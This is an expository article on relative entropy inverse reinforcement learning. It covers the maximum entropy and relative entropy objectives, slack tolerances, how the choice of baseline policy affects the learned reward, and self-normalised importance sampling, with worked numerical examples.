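# Importance-weighted inverse reinforcement learning from non-expert trajectories

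## Learning a reward when the environment's dynamics are unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour, and expresses that goal as a reward function, which scores each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. Writing the reward function is often the difficult part. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot can exploit a poorly specified reward in ways its designer did not want. They add that a human expert may find it easier or safer to demonstrate a task than to encode it.

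Russell's 1998 definition of inverse reinforcement learning, reproduced in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), gives the learner measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, along with a model of the physical environment. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) removes the need for that model. Its method takes a fixed set of trajectories from a policy that need not perform the task well, and reweights them to estimate a quantity that would otherwise require planning.

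### States, policies and feature counts

Most work in the field models the agent and its environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as the position and velocity of a car, and takes an action a, such as accelerating. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). These transition probabilities, called the dynamics of the environment, depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states visited and actions taken. The horizon H is the number of steps in the trajectory.

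The reward R(s, a) scores a single step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward forty steps away is multiplied by about two thirds. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Boularias and colleagues, like much of the earlier literature, assume that the reward is linear in a set of features that a designer supplies. A feature fᵢ(s, a) is a number describing one aspect of a step, for instance 1 if the car is off the track and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum:

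R(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a)

The coefficients θ are the reward weights, and they are what the learner has to find. Adding up each feature along a trajectory, with the same discounting, gives its feature counts:

fᵢ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ fᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)

The return is then θ · f(τ), the dot product of the reward weights and the feature counts. Suppose each step off the track has weight −1, reaching the finish has weight 5, and there is no discounting. A run that spends two steps off the track and then finishes has a return of 3.

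Because the reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same expected feature counts have the same expected return, whatever the reward weights are. A learner that matches the expert's expected feature counts therefore does as well as the expert under the expert's reward, even without knowing that reward.

### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

The demonstrations do not determine the reward. If the reward is constant, for example zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell characterised the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), credit them with first noticing how large and degenerate that set can be.

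Some of this ambiguity in the reward is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is optimal, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. Other differences matter, but only in states that the demonstrations never reach. For example, if a driver is recorded only in summer, the data don't show how much she would slow down on ice, so two rewards that match for summer driving can differ completely for winter driving.

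Matching the expert's feature counts still leaves ambiguity, because many policies can produce the same counts. The ambiguity is worse when the expert is imperfect, because often no single optimal policy has the expert's feature counts. The learner then has to mix several optimal policies, and many mixtures produce the same counts.

### The maximum entropy answer

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity by choosing a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Among all distributions whose average feature counts match the demonstrated ones, they take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the feature counts do not supply. In a deterministic environment, where each action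 has exactly one outcome, the solution has a simple form:

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

The partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over every possible trajectory, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Poor trajectories still have some probability, so one mistake by the expert does not rule out an otherwise sensible reward.

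To illustrate the importance of working with whole trajectories, Ziebart and colleagues use a map where three equally good paths connect two points and two of the paths share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that chooses action by action splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the path that branches off alone gets one half and the other two get a quarter each.

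Finding the maximum entropy distribution turns out to be equivalent to finding the reward weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood L(θ), averaged over demonstrations, tells the learner which way to move the weights:

∇L(θ) = f̂ − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ)

Here f̂ is the average feature counts of the demonstrations, and the sum runs over all trajectories. The gradient is the demonstrated feature average minus the average expected under the current reward. A feature's weight therefore goes up when the expert shows more of that feature than the model predicts, and down when the expert shows less. At the optimum, the two averages are equal.

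For example, suppose a walker can cross a field by three routes, with zero, one and two muddy steps, and the demonstrations average half a muddy step. The only feature is the number of muddy steps, and θ is its weight. At θ = 0, the three routes are equally likely, so the predicted average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which means the weight should fall. At θ = −1, the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so Z is about 1.50 and the predicted average is 0.42. The gradient is now slightly positive, so the weight has fallen too far. The predicted average matches the demonstrated average at θ ≈ −0.83.

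### The term that needs a model

The first term of the gradient is easy to compute because the learner only has to average over the recorded demonstrations. The second is harder because it involves all possible trajectories. This is manageable with three muddy routes, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions available at each of forty steps, there are already about 9 × 10²⁷ action sequences.

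Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming to avoid listing trajectories. A backward pass starts from the end states and computes, for each state and action, the total exponentiated reward of all the paths that can follow. Ratios of these totals give the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass then starts from the initial state and computes how often the agent would visit each state, which gives the predicted feature counts. Both passes multiply by the transition probabilities at every step, so the procedure cannot run without them.

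The dynamics were known in the problem that motivated the 2008 work. The researchers wanted to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from GPS records of 25 drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The environment was the road network, with over 300,000 road segments as states, and a map gives its dynamics exactly. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the learned reward overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

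For a robot arm swinging a ball on a string, the transition probabilities are not known in advance. We can estimate them from data and then proceed as before. Osa and colleagues note that a model, when available, makes efficient use of data, but that learning one can be very difficult, particularly for systems with nonlinear dynamics. Errors in the model also cause errors in the predicted feature counts, and therefore in the learned reward.

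The other remedy is to let a reinforcement learning algorithm find the behaviour that the current reward implies, by trial and error in the real environment or a simulator, and then count the features in that behaviour. This requires no transition probabilities, but the reward weights change at every gradient step, and each change requires a new policy. Gleave and Toyer describe repeating this at every update as extremely demanding computationally, and Boularias and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that call a reinforcement learning routine inside their main loop. In a broader survey, Arora and Doshi find that solving the decision process takes most of the running time of each iteration, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe a state.

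Ziebart and colleagues extend the 2008 model to environments with uncertain outcomes by multiplying exp(θ · f(τ)) by the transition probabilities along the trajectory. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and Gleave and Toyer show how it can fail. In their example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path, or try a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a state worth −100. The shortcut is a bad choice, but the formula treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can select for a fixed penalty of ln 2 in return. With heavy enough discounting, it therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. The relative entropy method uses the same product of transition probabilities and exponentiated return, so it can have the same problem.

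### Estimating one average with samples from another source

Importance sampling can avoid computing the second term directly, because it estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. A die illustrates the method.

Suppose that a loaded die shows six half the time and each other face one time in ten. Its mean is 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 4.5. Someone who has only a fair die to roll can still estimate this number. The fair die shows six too rarely, by a factor of (1/2) ÷ (1/6) = 3, so each six receives a weight of 3. It shows every other face too often, and those rolls receive a weight of (1/10) ÷ (1/6) = 0.6. Six rolls that happen to show each face once give

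(3 × 6 + 0.6 × 15) / 6 = 27 / 6 = 4.5

whereas their unweighted mean is 3.5. The factors 3 and 0.6 are importance weights: the probability of an outcome under the distribution of interest, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the sample. The second probability must not be zero for any outcome that the first allows.

Often we know only the relative odds of the loaded die, not its exact probabilities. If a six is five times as likely as any other face, we can give sixes a weight of 5 and other rolls a weight of 1, then divide by the total weight instead of the number of rolls. For the same six rolls this gives (5 × 6 + 15) / 10, which is again 4.5. Gleave and Toyer derive the general rule. It is useful in inverse reinforcement learning because exp(θ · f(τ)) is easy to compute, but converting it into a probability requires the partition function, which involves every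 possible trajectory.

Real samples usually don't contain each face equally often. Ten rolls of a fair die might come out as 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, 5, 5, 1, 3, 2. Their plain mean is 3.2. The weighted estimate is (30 + 26) / 14 = 4.0, which is closer to 4.5 but still too low because the sample contains only one six. That roll carries more than a third of the total weight.

In the method of Boularias and colleagues, trajectories correspond to the rolls, and feature counts to the numbers on the faces. The fair die corresponds to the non-expert policy that produced the trajectories, and the loaded die to the target distribution, which is the distribution over trajectories that the current reward weights imply. In the 2011 version, the target distribution also includes a factor for a reference policy. When the reward weights change, the learner recalculates the importance weights and reuses the same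 trajectories, just as the ten rolls above could be reused for a die loaded differently. The transition probabilities cancel out of the calculation, so the learner doesn't need them.

The method therefore takes three inputs: demonstrations, which are the expert's recorded trajectories; background samples, which are trajectories from the non-expert policy together with the probability that this policy gave to each action it took; and a list of features. It outputs only the vector of reward weights θ. To obtain behaviour, someone must still compute a policy that does well under the learned reward, by planning or by reinforcement learning, but only once at the end instead of at every update. This last step can also require a model. In their racetrack and gridworld tests, Boularias and colleagues used the true transition probabilities to compute the policies by which they judged the learned rewards.

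## The relative entropy objective and the reward it defines

The maximum entropy model uses the most even distribution over trajectories that reproduces the demonstrated feature averages. Boularias and colleagues instead choose the distribution closest to a reference, which is the distribution over trajectories that a fixed baseline policy produces in the environment. The learned distribution differs from this reference only as much as the demonstrations require, and the reward weights describe the difference.

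The probability of a trajectory under the baseline has two factors:

Q(τ) = D(τ) U(τ)

D(τ) comes from the environment and is the probability of the first state times the transition probabilities along the trajectory. U(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the baseline policy gives to the actions taken. If the baseline chooses among five actions with equal probability for forty steps, U(τ) is (1/5)⁴⁰ for every trajectory.

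Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution P is from Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) ln (P(τ) / Q(τ))

The relative entropy of the learned trajectory distribution P with respect to the baseline distribution Q is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P gives positive probability to a trajectory that has zero probability under Q. If the baseline policy never brakes, the learned distribution therefore cannot include braking, however often the expert brakes.

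In the muddy field example, the demonstrations again average half a muddy step, and the baseline picks each of the three routes a third of the time. Many distributions over the routes have this average, and the minimisation selects the one with the lowest relative entropy to the baseline. Splitting evenly between the clean route and the one-step route gives a relative entropy of 0.41. Taking the clean route three quarters of the time and the muddiest route otherwise gives 0.54. The minimum is about 0.20, with probabilities of 0.616 for the clean route, 0.268 for the one-step route and 0.116 for the muddiest. These are the maximum entropy probabilities for θ ≈ −0.83, because the baseline is uniform.

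### The constrained problem

Boularias and colleagues do not ask for an exact match with the demonstrations. They give each feature i a tolerance εᵢ, called the slack here, and solve the following problem:

minimise Σ P(τ) ln (P(τ) / Q(τ))

subject to |Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i,

Σ P(τ) = 1, and P(τ) ≥ 0 for every trajectory.

As before, f̂ᵢ is the demonstrated average, and all trajectories have the same horizon H. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the problem uses only the averages of its behaviour.

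The idea of staying close to a reference comes from reinforcement learning. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, improve a policy using data from earlier trials. A policy chosen purely for its return would tend to avoid any state where the data happen to contain only bad actions, so they maximise the return while limiting the relative entropy between the new policy's behaviour and the observed behaviour. Their solution multiplies the observed distribution by an exponential. In inverse reinforcement learning the reward is unknown, so Boularias and colleagues instead minimise relative entropy, subject to constraints from the demonstrations.

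The tolerances come from *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization* (Dudík and Schapire, 2006). *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) gives a longer account and applies the theory to maps of where bird species live. The cells of the map correspond to trajectories, sightings to demonstrations, and variables such as temperature to features. A species may have a hundred recorded sightings or fewer. The average temperature at those sites will almost never equal the true average over the species' range, so a model that matches the sample average exactly also fits the sampling error. With many features, the overfitting can be severe. The same problem arises with ten recorded drives around a racetrack.

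### How the reward weights appear

The derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, which turn each constraint into a penalty in the objective. Each tolerance is really two constraints, because the predicted average may neither exceed f̂ᵢ + εᵢ nor fall below f̂ᵢ − εᵢ. Let aᵢ ≥ 0 be the multiplier for the upper limit and bᵢ ≥ 0 the multiplier for the lower one. At the solution, a multiplier is zero unless the predicted average sits exactly at its limit. The average cannot sit at both limits at once, so at least one of the two is zero. If we write θᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ, then aᵢ + bᵢ = |θᵢ|, and the Lagrangian is

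L(P, θ, η) = Σ P(τ) ln (P(τ) / Q(τ)) − Σᵢ θᵢ (Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ) − Σᵢ |θᵢ| εᵢ + η (Σ P(τ) − 1)

where η is the multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of a single trajectory to zero gives

ln (P(τ) / Q(τ)) − θ · f(τ) + η + 1 = 0

and therefore P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ) − η − 1). The factor exp(−η − 1) is the same for every trajectory, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. We can write it as 1/Z(θ):

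P(τ | θ) = Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ))

The multipliers θ, introduced as penalties on the feature constraints, appear in the target distribution where the maximum entropy model has its reward weights. Under this distribution, a trajectory's probability is its baseline probability times the exponential of its return, divided by the partition function.

Substituting this P back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of θ alone, called the dual:

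g(θ) = θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ) − Σᵢ |θᵢ| εᵢ

The learner maximises g. The original problem had one unknown for every possible trajectory, while the dual has one for every feature. It is also concave, so it has no false peaks where a gradient method could get stuck. The direction of ascent is

∂g/∂θᵢ = f̂ᵢ − Σ P(τ | θ) fᵢ(τ) − αᵢ εᵢ

where αᵢ is 1 if θᵢ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. This is a subgradient rather than a gradient, because |θᵢ| has a corner at zero and no single slope there. The first two terms are the maximum entropy gradient. The second still depends on the unknown transition probabilities in D(τ), so the learner estimates it from background samples.

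### What the slack does

Apart from a constant, the first two terms of the dual are the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The slack subtracts an L1 penalty, Σᵢ εᵢ|θᵢ|, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight. A feature whose demonstrated average is uncertain gets a large εᵢ, and so a larger penalty for the same weight. Dudík and colleagues point out that the penalty amounts to a Bayesian prior that the weights follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.

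In the muddy field, a slack of 0.2 allows a predicted average from 0.3 to 0.7. The uniform baseline predicts 1, so the closest permitted distribution has an average of 0.7, and the weight shrinks from −0.83 to −0.47. If the slack is 0.5 or more, the baseline already satisfies the constraint, so the weight is zero and the learner infers no preference about mud. In general, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if, with that weight set to zero, its predicted average differs from its average in the demonstrations by more than the slack. The slack also affects whether finite optimal weights exist.

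The penalty had appeared in inverse reinforcement learning before 2011. Ziebart and colleagues cited Dudík and Schapire's result and noted that uncertainty about the feature averages leads to an L1 term.

To set the slack, Boularias and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean:

εᵢ = √(−ln(1 − δ) / 2n) × (1 − γᴴ⁺¹) / (1 − γ) × (max fᵢ − min fᵢ)

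The first factor shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. The other two are the range of the feature at a single step and the discounted number of steps, and their product is the largest possible range of the feature count.

With 10 demonstrations, a horizon of 40, a discount factor of 0.99, a feature between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence (δ = 0.95), the first factor is √(3.00 / 20) ≈ 0.387 and the second is about 33.8, so ε ≈ 13. The feature count is at most about 34. If the expert's average off-track count were 2, a prediction of 15 would be acceptable. Because ε is inversely proportional to the square root of n, reducing it to 1.3 would take 1,000 demonstrations.

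The formula only makes sense if δ is a confidence level, since ε grows as δ approaches 1. But the paper's next sentence calls δ an upper bound on the probability of a large error, so a cautious user would choose a small value. Putting δ = 0.05 into the formula gives ε ≈ 1.7, a width at which Hoeffding's inequality guarantees practically nothing. Dudík and colleagues give a version in which δ is an error probability. For k features, it replaces the first factor with √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n), which covers errors in both directions and in all the features at once. With a 5% error probability, ε in the example is 14.5 for one feature and about 22 for a hundred.

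These values are large because the inequality is a worst-case bound for each feature. For instance, a run might cross a finish line at most once, so the count lies between 0 and 1. The formula still multiplies the one-step range by 34, which gives a slack of 13 and would hold the weight at zero whatever the expert did. Using the range of the count itself would give a slack of 0.39. Dudík and colleagues suggest a more practical rule, which they use in their bird experiments. It sets each slack to the feature's sample standard deviation, divided by √n and multiplied by a tuning constant shared by all features. If an off-track count has a standard deviation of 3 across demonstrations, ten demonstrations give a slack of about 0.95 times that constant.

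The slack also limits the difference in return. Each predicted average is within εᵢ of the demonstrated one, so under the learned reward the expected return of P is within Σᵢ εᵢ|θᵢ| of the demonstrations' average return. Boularias and colleagues give this as the bound on the gap to the expert. If the demonstrated averages are off by up to εᵢ, the gap to the expert's true expected return can be twice this bound. With a slack of 13 and a weight of −1 for driving off the track, even the smaller bound allows a difference of 13 in return from that feature alone.

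### What the baseline policy does to the answer

The baseline policy is part of the objective, so changing it changes the reward, even with unlimited data. The sampling policy, which produces the background samples, affects only the accuracy of the estimate.

A uniform baseline recovers the maximum entropy model when the horizon is fixed and every state has the same number of actions. U(τ) is then the same for all trajectories and cancels between Q(τ) and Z(θ), leaving the product of transition probabilities and exponentiated return that Ziebart and colleagues use for uncertain environments.

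Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this product solves a relative entropy problem whose reference contains only the environment's part, D(τ). The two methods are therefore the same model with different references. Snoswell and colleagues also show that the match depends on trajectories having equal length. When lengths vary, under a uniform baseline with five actions, each additional step divides U(τ) by five, which has the same effect as a reward of −1.6 per step. A run that finishes ten steps sooner therefore gains a factor of almost ten million in U(τ). Fixing the horizon, as Boularias and colleagues do, avoids this.

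States with different numbers of actions cause a similar problem. On the three-path map of Ziebart and colleagues, a baseline that chooses uniformly at each junction gives the path that branches off alone a higher probability than either of the others. With zero reward, the relative entropy model keeps those probabilities, whereas the maximum entropy model makes all three paths equally likely.

For any other baseline, the learned reward describes only how the expert differs from that policy. We can see this by moving U(τ) into the exponent:

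P(τ | θ) ∝ D(τ) exp(θ · f(τ) + ln U(τ))

The behaviour depends on the sum of the learned return and ln U(τ), so if the baseline changes and the behaviour stays the same, the learned return must offset the change in ln U(τ). Relative to the return learned from a uniform baseline, it shifts by −ln U(τ), ignoring constants. Osa and colleagues equivalently describe the baseline as an extra feature whose value is the log of the reference probability and whose weight stays at 1. They add that the learner could also fit this weight.

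The table applies three baselines to the muddy field, with the same demonstrations and no slack.

| Baseline policy | Its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 muddy steps | Learned weight on mud |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses evenly | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.83 |
| Avoids mud as much as the expert | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0 |
| Avoids mud more than the expert | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | +1.17 |

All three rows lead to the same target distribution, with probabilities 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. In the last row, the baseline gives muddy routes such low probability that the learned weight must be positive to bring the average back up to one half. Taken alone, that weight suggests that the expert likes mud, and a planner that used it as the reward would choose the muddiest route. Adding the log of the baseline probability, which contributes −2 per muddy step, gives −0.83 again.

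The correction is exact here because the log of the baseline probability is a multiple of the one feature plus a constant. If the features cannot express ln U(τ), changing the baseline also changes the target distribution. The formula discounts the features but not the terms of ln U(τ), so adding the log probability of each action to an ordinary discounted reward does not exactly reproduce the model.

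A non-uniform baseline can still be useful. Osa and colleagues say that one is often desirable for physical systems, and mention work that uses the passive dynamics, which is how the system moves when nothing drives it. With a baseline of smooth arm movements, for example, the reward would not have to account for the smoothness of the expert's movements, and the features could mainly describe the task. Boularias and colleagues leave the choice open in their derivation. If the goal is a reward that can be read or optimised on its own, a uniform baseline is the safer choice.

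### Lucky outcomes that no policy can secure

The constraints require P to be a probability distribution with roughly the right feature averages, but they allow distributions that no policy could produce. A policy controls only the actions, and the environment determines what follows, so every achievable distribution has the form D(τ)π(τ), with the transition probabilities unchanged. The target distribution multiplies D(τ) by exp(θ · f(τ)). When the same action can end well or badly, this makes the good outcome more likely than it is under the actual transition probabilities.

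The approximation in the 2008 model is the exact solution of the relative entropy problem, so better computation cannot remove the bias. The bias arises because P can be a distribution that no policy can achieve. In relative entropy policy search, Peters and colleagues rule out such distributions with a constraint that ties the distribution of states to the transition probabilities. The 2011 problem has no such constraint.

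We can calculate the size of the effect in Gleave and Toyer's shortcut example, where the shortcut is equally likely to lead to the goal, worth 1, or to a state worth −100. Suppose there is no discounting, the middle state of the safe path is worth 0, and the baseline chooses the two actions equally often. The baseline probabilities are then 1/2 for the safe path and 1/4 for each outcome of the shortcut. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its return gives 0.5e, 0.25e and 0.25e⁻¹⁰⁰, and dividing these by their total gives the third column below.

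| Trajectory | Baseline probability | Relative entropy model | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path to the goal | 1/2 | 2/3 | almost 1 |
| Shortcut reaches the goal | 1/4 | 1/3 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |
| Shortcut leads to the −100 state | 1/4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²³ |

Under the relative entropy model P, the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and practically never fails, even though the shortcut actually fails half the time. The expected return under P is 1. A real agent that took the shortcut a third of the time would fail one time in six and have an average return of about −16. The bound on the difference in return therefore applies to P, but not necessarily to a policy that copies P's action probabilities.

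The last column comes from maximum causal entropy, a later model by Ziebart and colleagues that handles chance correctly. It chooses among policies and measures only the randomness of the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at each step. Gleave and Toyer derive the solution as a recursion:

Q_soft(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q_soft(s, a)

The probability of an action is exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)). Q_soft averages over next states before the exponential is applied, so a bad outcome counts in full against the action that risks it. In the example, the safe path has a value of 1 and the shortcut (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5, so the odds against the shortcut are e⁵⁰·⁵ to one. If the agent takes the shortcut, its two outcomes are equally likely.

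The two models are closer than the table suggests. For any distribution that a policy can produce, D(τ) cancels in the ratio of P(τ) to Q(τ). With a uniform baseline and no discounting, the relative entropy is then a constant minus the causal entropy, so minimising it over policies alone would give the causal model. Including D(τ) in Q(τ) also avoids another error, which Gleave and Toyer describe for ordinary trajectory entropy. Trajectory entropy includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. With zero reward, this would give the three trajectories in the table equal probability, and the agent would take the shortcut two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under both the baseline and the relative entropy model.

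The causal model's recursion averages over next states, and reweighting whole trajectories one at a time does not provide that average. The methods that Gleave and Toyer review for learning without a dynamics model all assume that each action has exactly one outcome. Under that assumption, the causal model and the original maximum entropy model are the same.

Computing an optimal policy from the learned reward in the real environment removes part of the problem, because a correct planner does not assume that risks will turn out well. But the weights can still be wrong. Suppose the expert in the shortcut example takes the risk once in fifty tries, and so ends up in the bad state once in a hundred. Reproducing that failure rate requires the goal to be worth 3.5 more than the bad state under the relative entropy model, and 7.8 more under the causal model. The relative entropy figure is lower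 because that model treats the rarity of failure as something the expert could choose directly, so a mild dislike of the bad state is enough to explain it.

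## Estimating the gradient by reweighting sampled trajectories

The learner uses background samples, which the sampling policy π produced in the real environment, to estimate the feature averages under the target distribution. These samples already reflect the environment's dynamics, so the learner only has to correct for how π chose its actions.

### Why the dynamics cancel

The probability that the sampling policy produces a trajectory is D(τ) π(τ), where D(τ) is again the environment's part and π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the actions taken. The target distribution also contains D(τ), so the ratio of the two probabilities is

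P(τ | θ) / (D(τ) π(τ)) = U(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / (π(τ) Z(θ))

and D(τ) has disappeared. Suppose that a car's attempt to accelerate succeeds 90% of the time. The sampling policy accelerates half the time and the baseline policy one time in five. The sampling policy then accelerates successfully with probability 0.45 and the baseline with probability 0.18, a ratio of 0.4. For a failed attempt, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.02, and the ratio is again 0.4. The learner needs the two action probabilities but not the 90%.

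The cancellation requires both distributions to share the same environment and distribution of starting states. If the background samples started from the pit lane and the demonstrations from the start line, D(τ) for the samples would differ from D(τ) in the target, and the two would not cancel.

The partition function Z(θ) is still unknown, but the same samples provide an estimate of it. Write the importance weight of the j-th of N background samples as

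wⱼ = (U(τⱼ) / π(τⱼ)) exp(θ · f(τⱼ))

The average of these weights estimates Z(θ). Substituting it into the importance sampling formula gives the estimator of Boularias and colleagues:

∂ĝ/∂θᵢ = f̂ᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ fᵢ(τⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ − αᵢ εᵢ

The middle term is a weighted average of the samples' feature counts, as in the version of the die example where we knew only the relative odds. Statisticians call it self-normalised because the weights are divided by their total. Replacing the exact Z(θ) with a sample average is an approximation that biases the gradient estimate, although Boularias and colleagues write this step with an equals sign.

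Any factor common to all the weights cancels between the numerator and denominator, so neither distribution needs to be normalised, as *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) notes for the general case. When a uniform baseline makes U(τ) constant, the learner can set it to 1.

### The algorithm

The 2011 paper gives the formula without pseudo-code. A full procedure looks like this:

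1. Average the feature counts of the demonstrations to get f̂ᵢ for each feature. Choose a baseline policy U and a slack εᵢ for each feature.
2. Run the sampling policy N times for H steps, from the same distribution of starting states as the demonstrations. Record the states, the actions and the probability that the policy gave to each action taken.
3. For each background sample, compute the feature counts f(τⱼ) and the log ratio Σₜ [ln U(aₜ | sₜ) − ln π(aₜ | sₜ)].
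4. Set all the reward weights θ to zero.
5. For each background sample, add θ · f(τⱼ) to the log ratio. The result is ln wⱼ.
6. Subtract the largest ln wⱼ from all of them, take exponentials, and divide each by the total. The subtraction leaves the normalised weights unchanged and keeps very large returns from overflowing the computer's arithmetic.
7. Compute the estimated gradient for each feature. If θᵢ is zero and the predicted average is within εᵢ of f̂ᵢ, leave θᵢ at zero.
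8. Otherwise, move θᵢ a small step in the direction of the gradient. Repeat from step 5 until the weights stop changing.

The learner interacts with the environment only in step 2. Each later pass takes a number of operations proportional to N times the number of features, regardless of the number of states.

The gradient in step 7 is the exact gradient of an approximate dual, in which the estimate Ẑ(θ) replaces Z(θ). This approximate dual is also concave, so the procedure has a well-defined answer for a given set of samples. If the learner drew new samples at each step, some of the errors would average out over the updates. Because it reuses the same samples, it converges smoothly to the optimum of the approximate dual rather than the true one, and we can't detect the error by watching its progress.

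### Ten moves to the left or right

A small example shows how large the error can be. An agent makes ten moves, each to the left or to the right. The only feature is the number of moves to the right, with no discounting. The baseline policy picks each direction with probability one half. The expert averages eight moves to the right, and the slack is zero.

We can solve this problem exactly. Under the target distribution, each move is independent and goes right with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ). For the average to be eight, this probability must be 0.8, so the true weight is θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

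Suppose the learner has eight background samples from the uniform policy, with 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9 right moves. The sampling policy and the baseline are the same, so the ratio U/π is 1 and each importance weight is exp(θ × count). The table gives the weights at θ = 1.

| Right moves | Samples | Weight of each | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 55 | 0.5% |
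| 5 | 3 | 148 | 4.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 403 | 4.0% |
| 7 | 1 | 1,097 | 10.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 8,103 | 80.0% |

The weighted average is 8.45 right moves, so the estimated gradient is 8 − 8.45 = −0.45. The exact average at θ = 1 is 7.31, so the true gradient is +0.69. The learner should increase the weight, but following the estimate would decrease it.

One trajectory causes most of the error. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences have nine or more right moves, so under the uniform policy a set of eight samples includes at least one of them about 8% of the time. This set includes one, which makes up an eighth of the sample but gets four fifths of the weight because of the exponential.

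### Effective sample size

The effective sample size summarises how concentrated the weights are:

ESS = (Σⱼ wⱼ)² / Σⱼ wⱼ²

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In the example, it is 1.5 at θ = 1. The number of right moves in a trajectory drawn directly from the target distribution has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the average over 1.5 such trajectories would have a standard error of about 1.1. The actual error is 1.14.

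The next table follows the same eight samples as the weight increases.

| θ | Estimated average | True average | Estimated gradient | True gradient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.24 | 6.22 | 0.76 | 1.78 | 3.6 |
| 0.76 | 8.00 | 6.81 | 0.00 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 8.45 | 7.31 | −0.45 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 1.39 | 8.79 | 8.00 | −0.79 | 0.00 | 1.2 |

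The procedure stops at θ ≈ 0.76, a little over half the true weight. In the exact model, this θ gives an average of only 6.8 right moves. The fit to the samples looks perfect because their weighted average is exactly eight, but two thirds of the importance weight is on the trajectory with nine right moves. If one of the trajectories with five right moves had instead had nine, the fitted θ would have been 0.53.

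The error may not matter for planning with a single feature, since any positive weight makes it optimal to move right every time. But when there are several features, an optimal policy depends on their relative weights, so an error of this size in one weight could change which policy is optimal.

The effective sample size falls from 8 to 1.2 because the target distribution moves away from the sampling policy as θ grows, so it is worth recomputing at every update. Its initial value is not very informative, because when θ = 0 and the sampling and baseline policies are the same, it equals N whatever the samples contain. The effective sample size also tends to fall as trajectories get longer.

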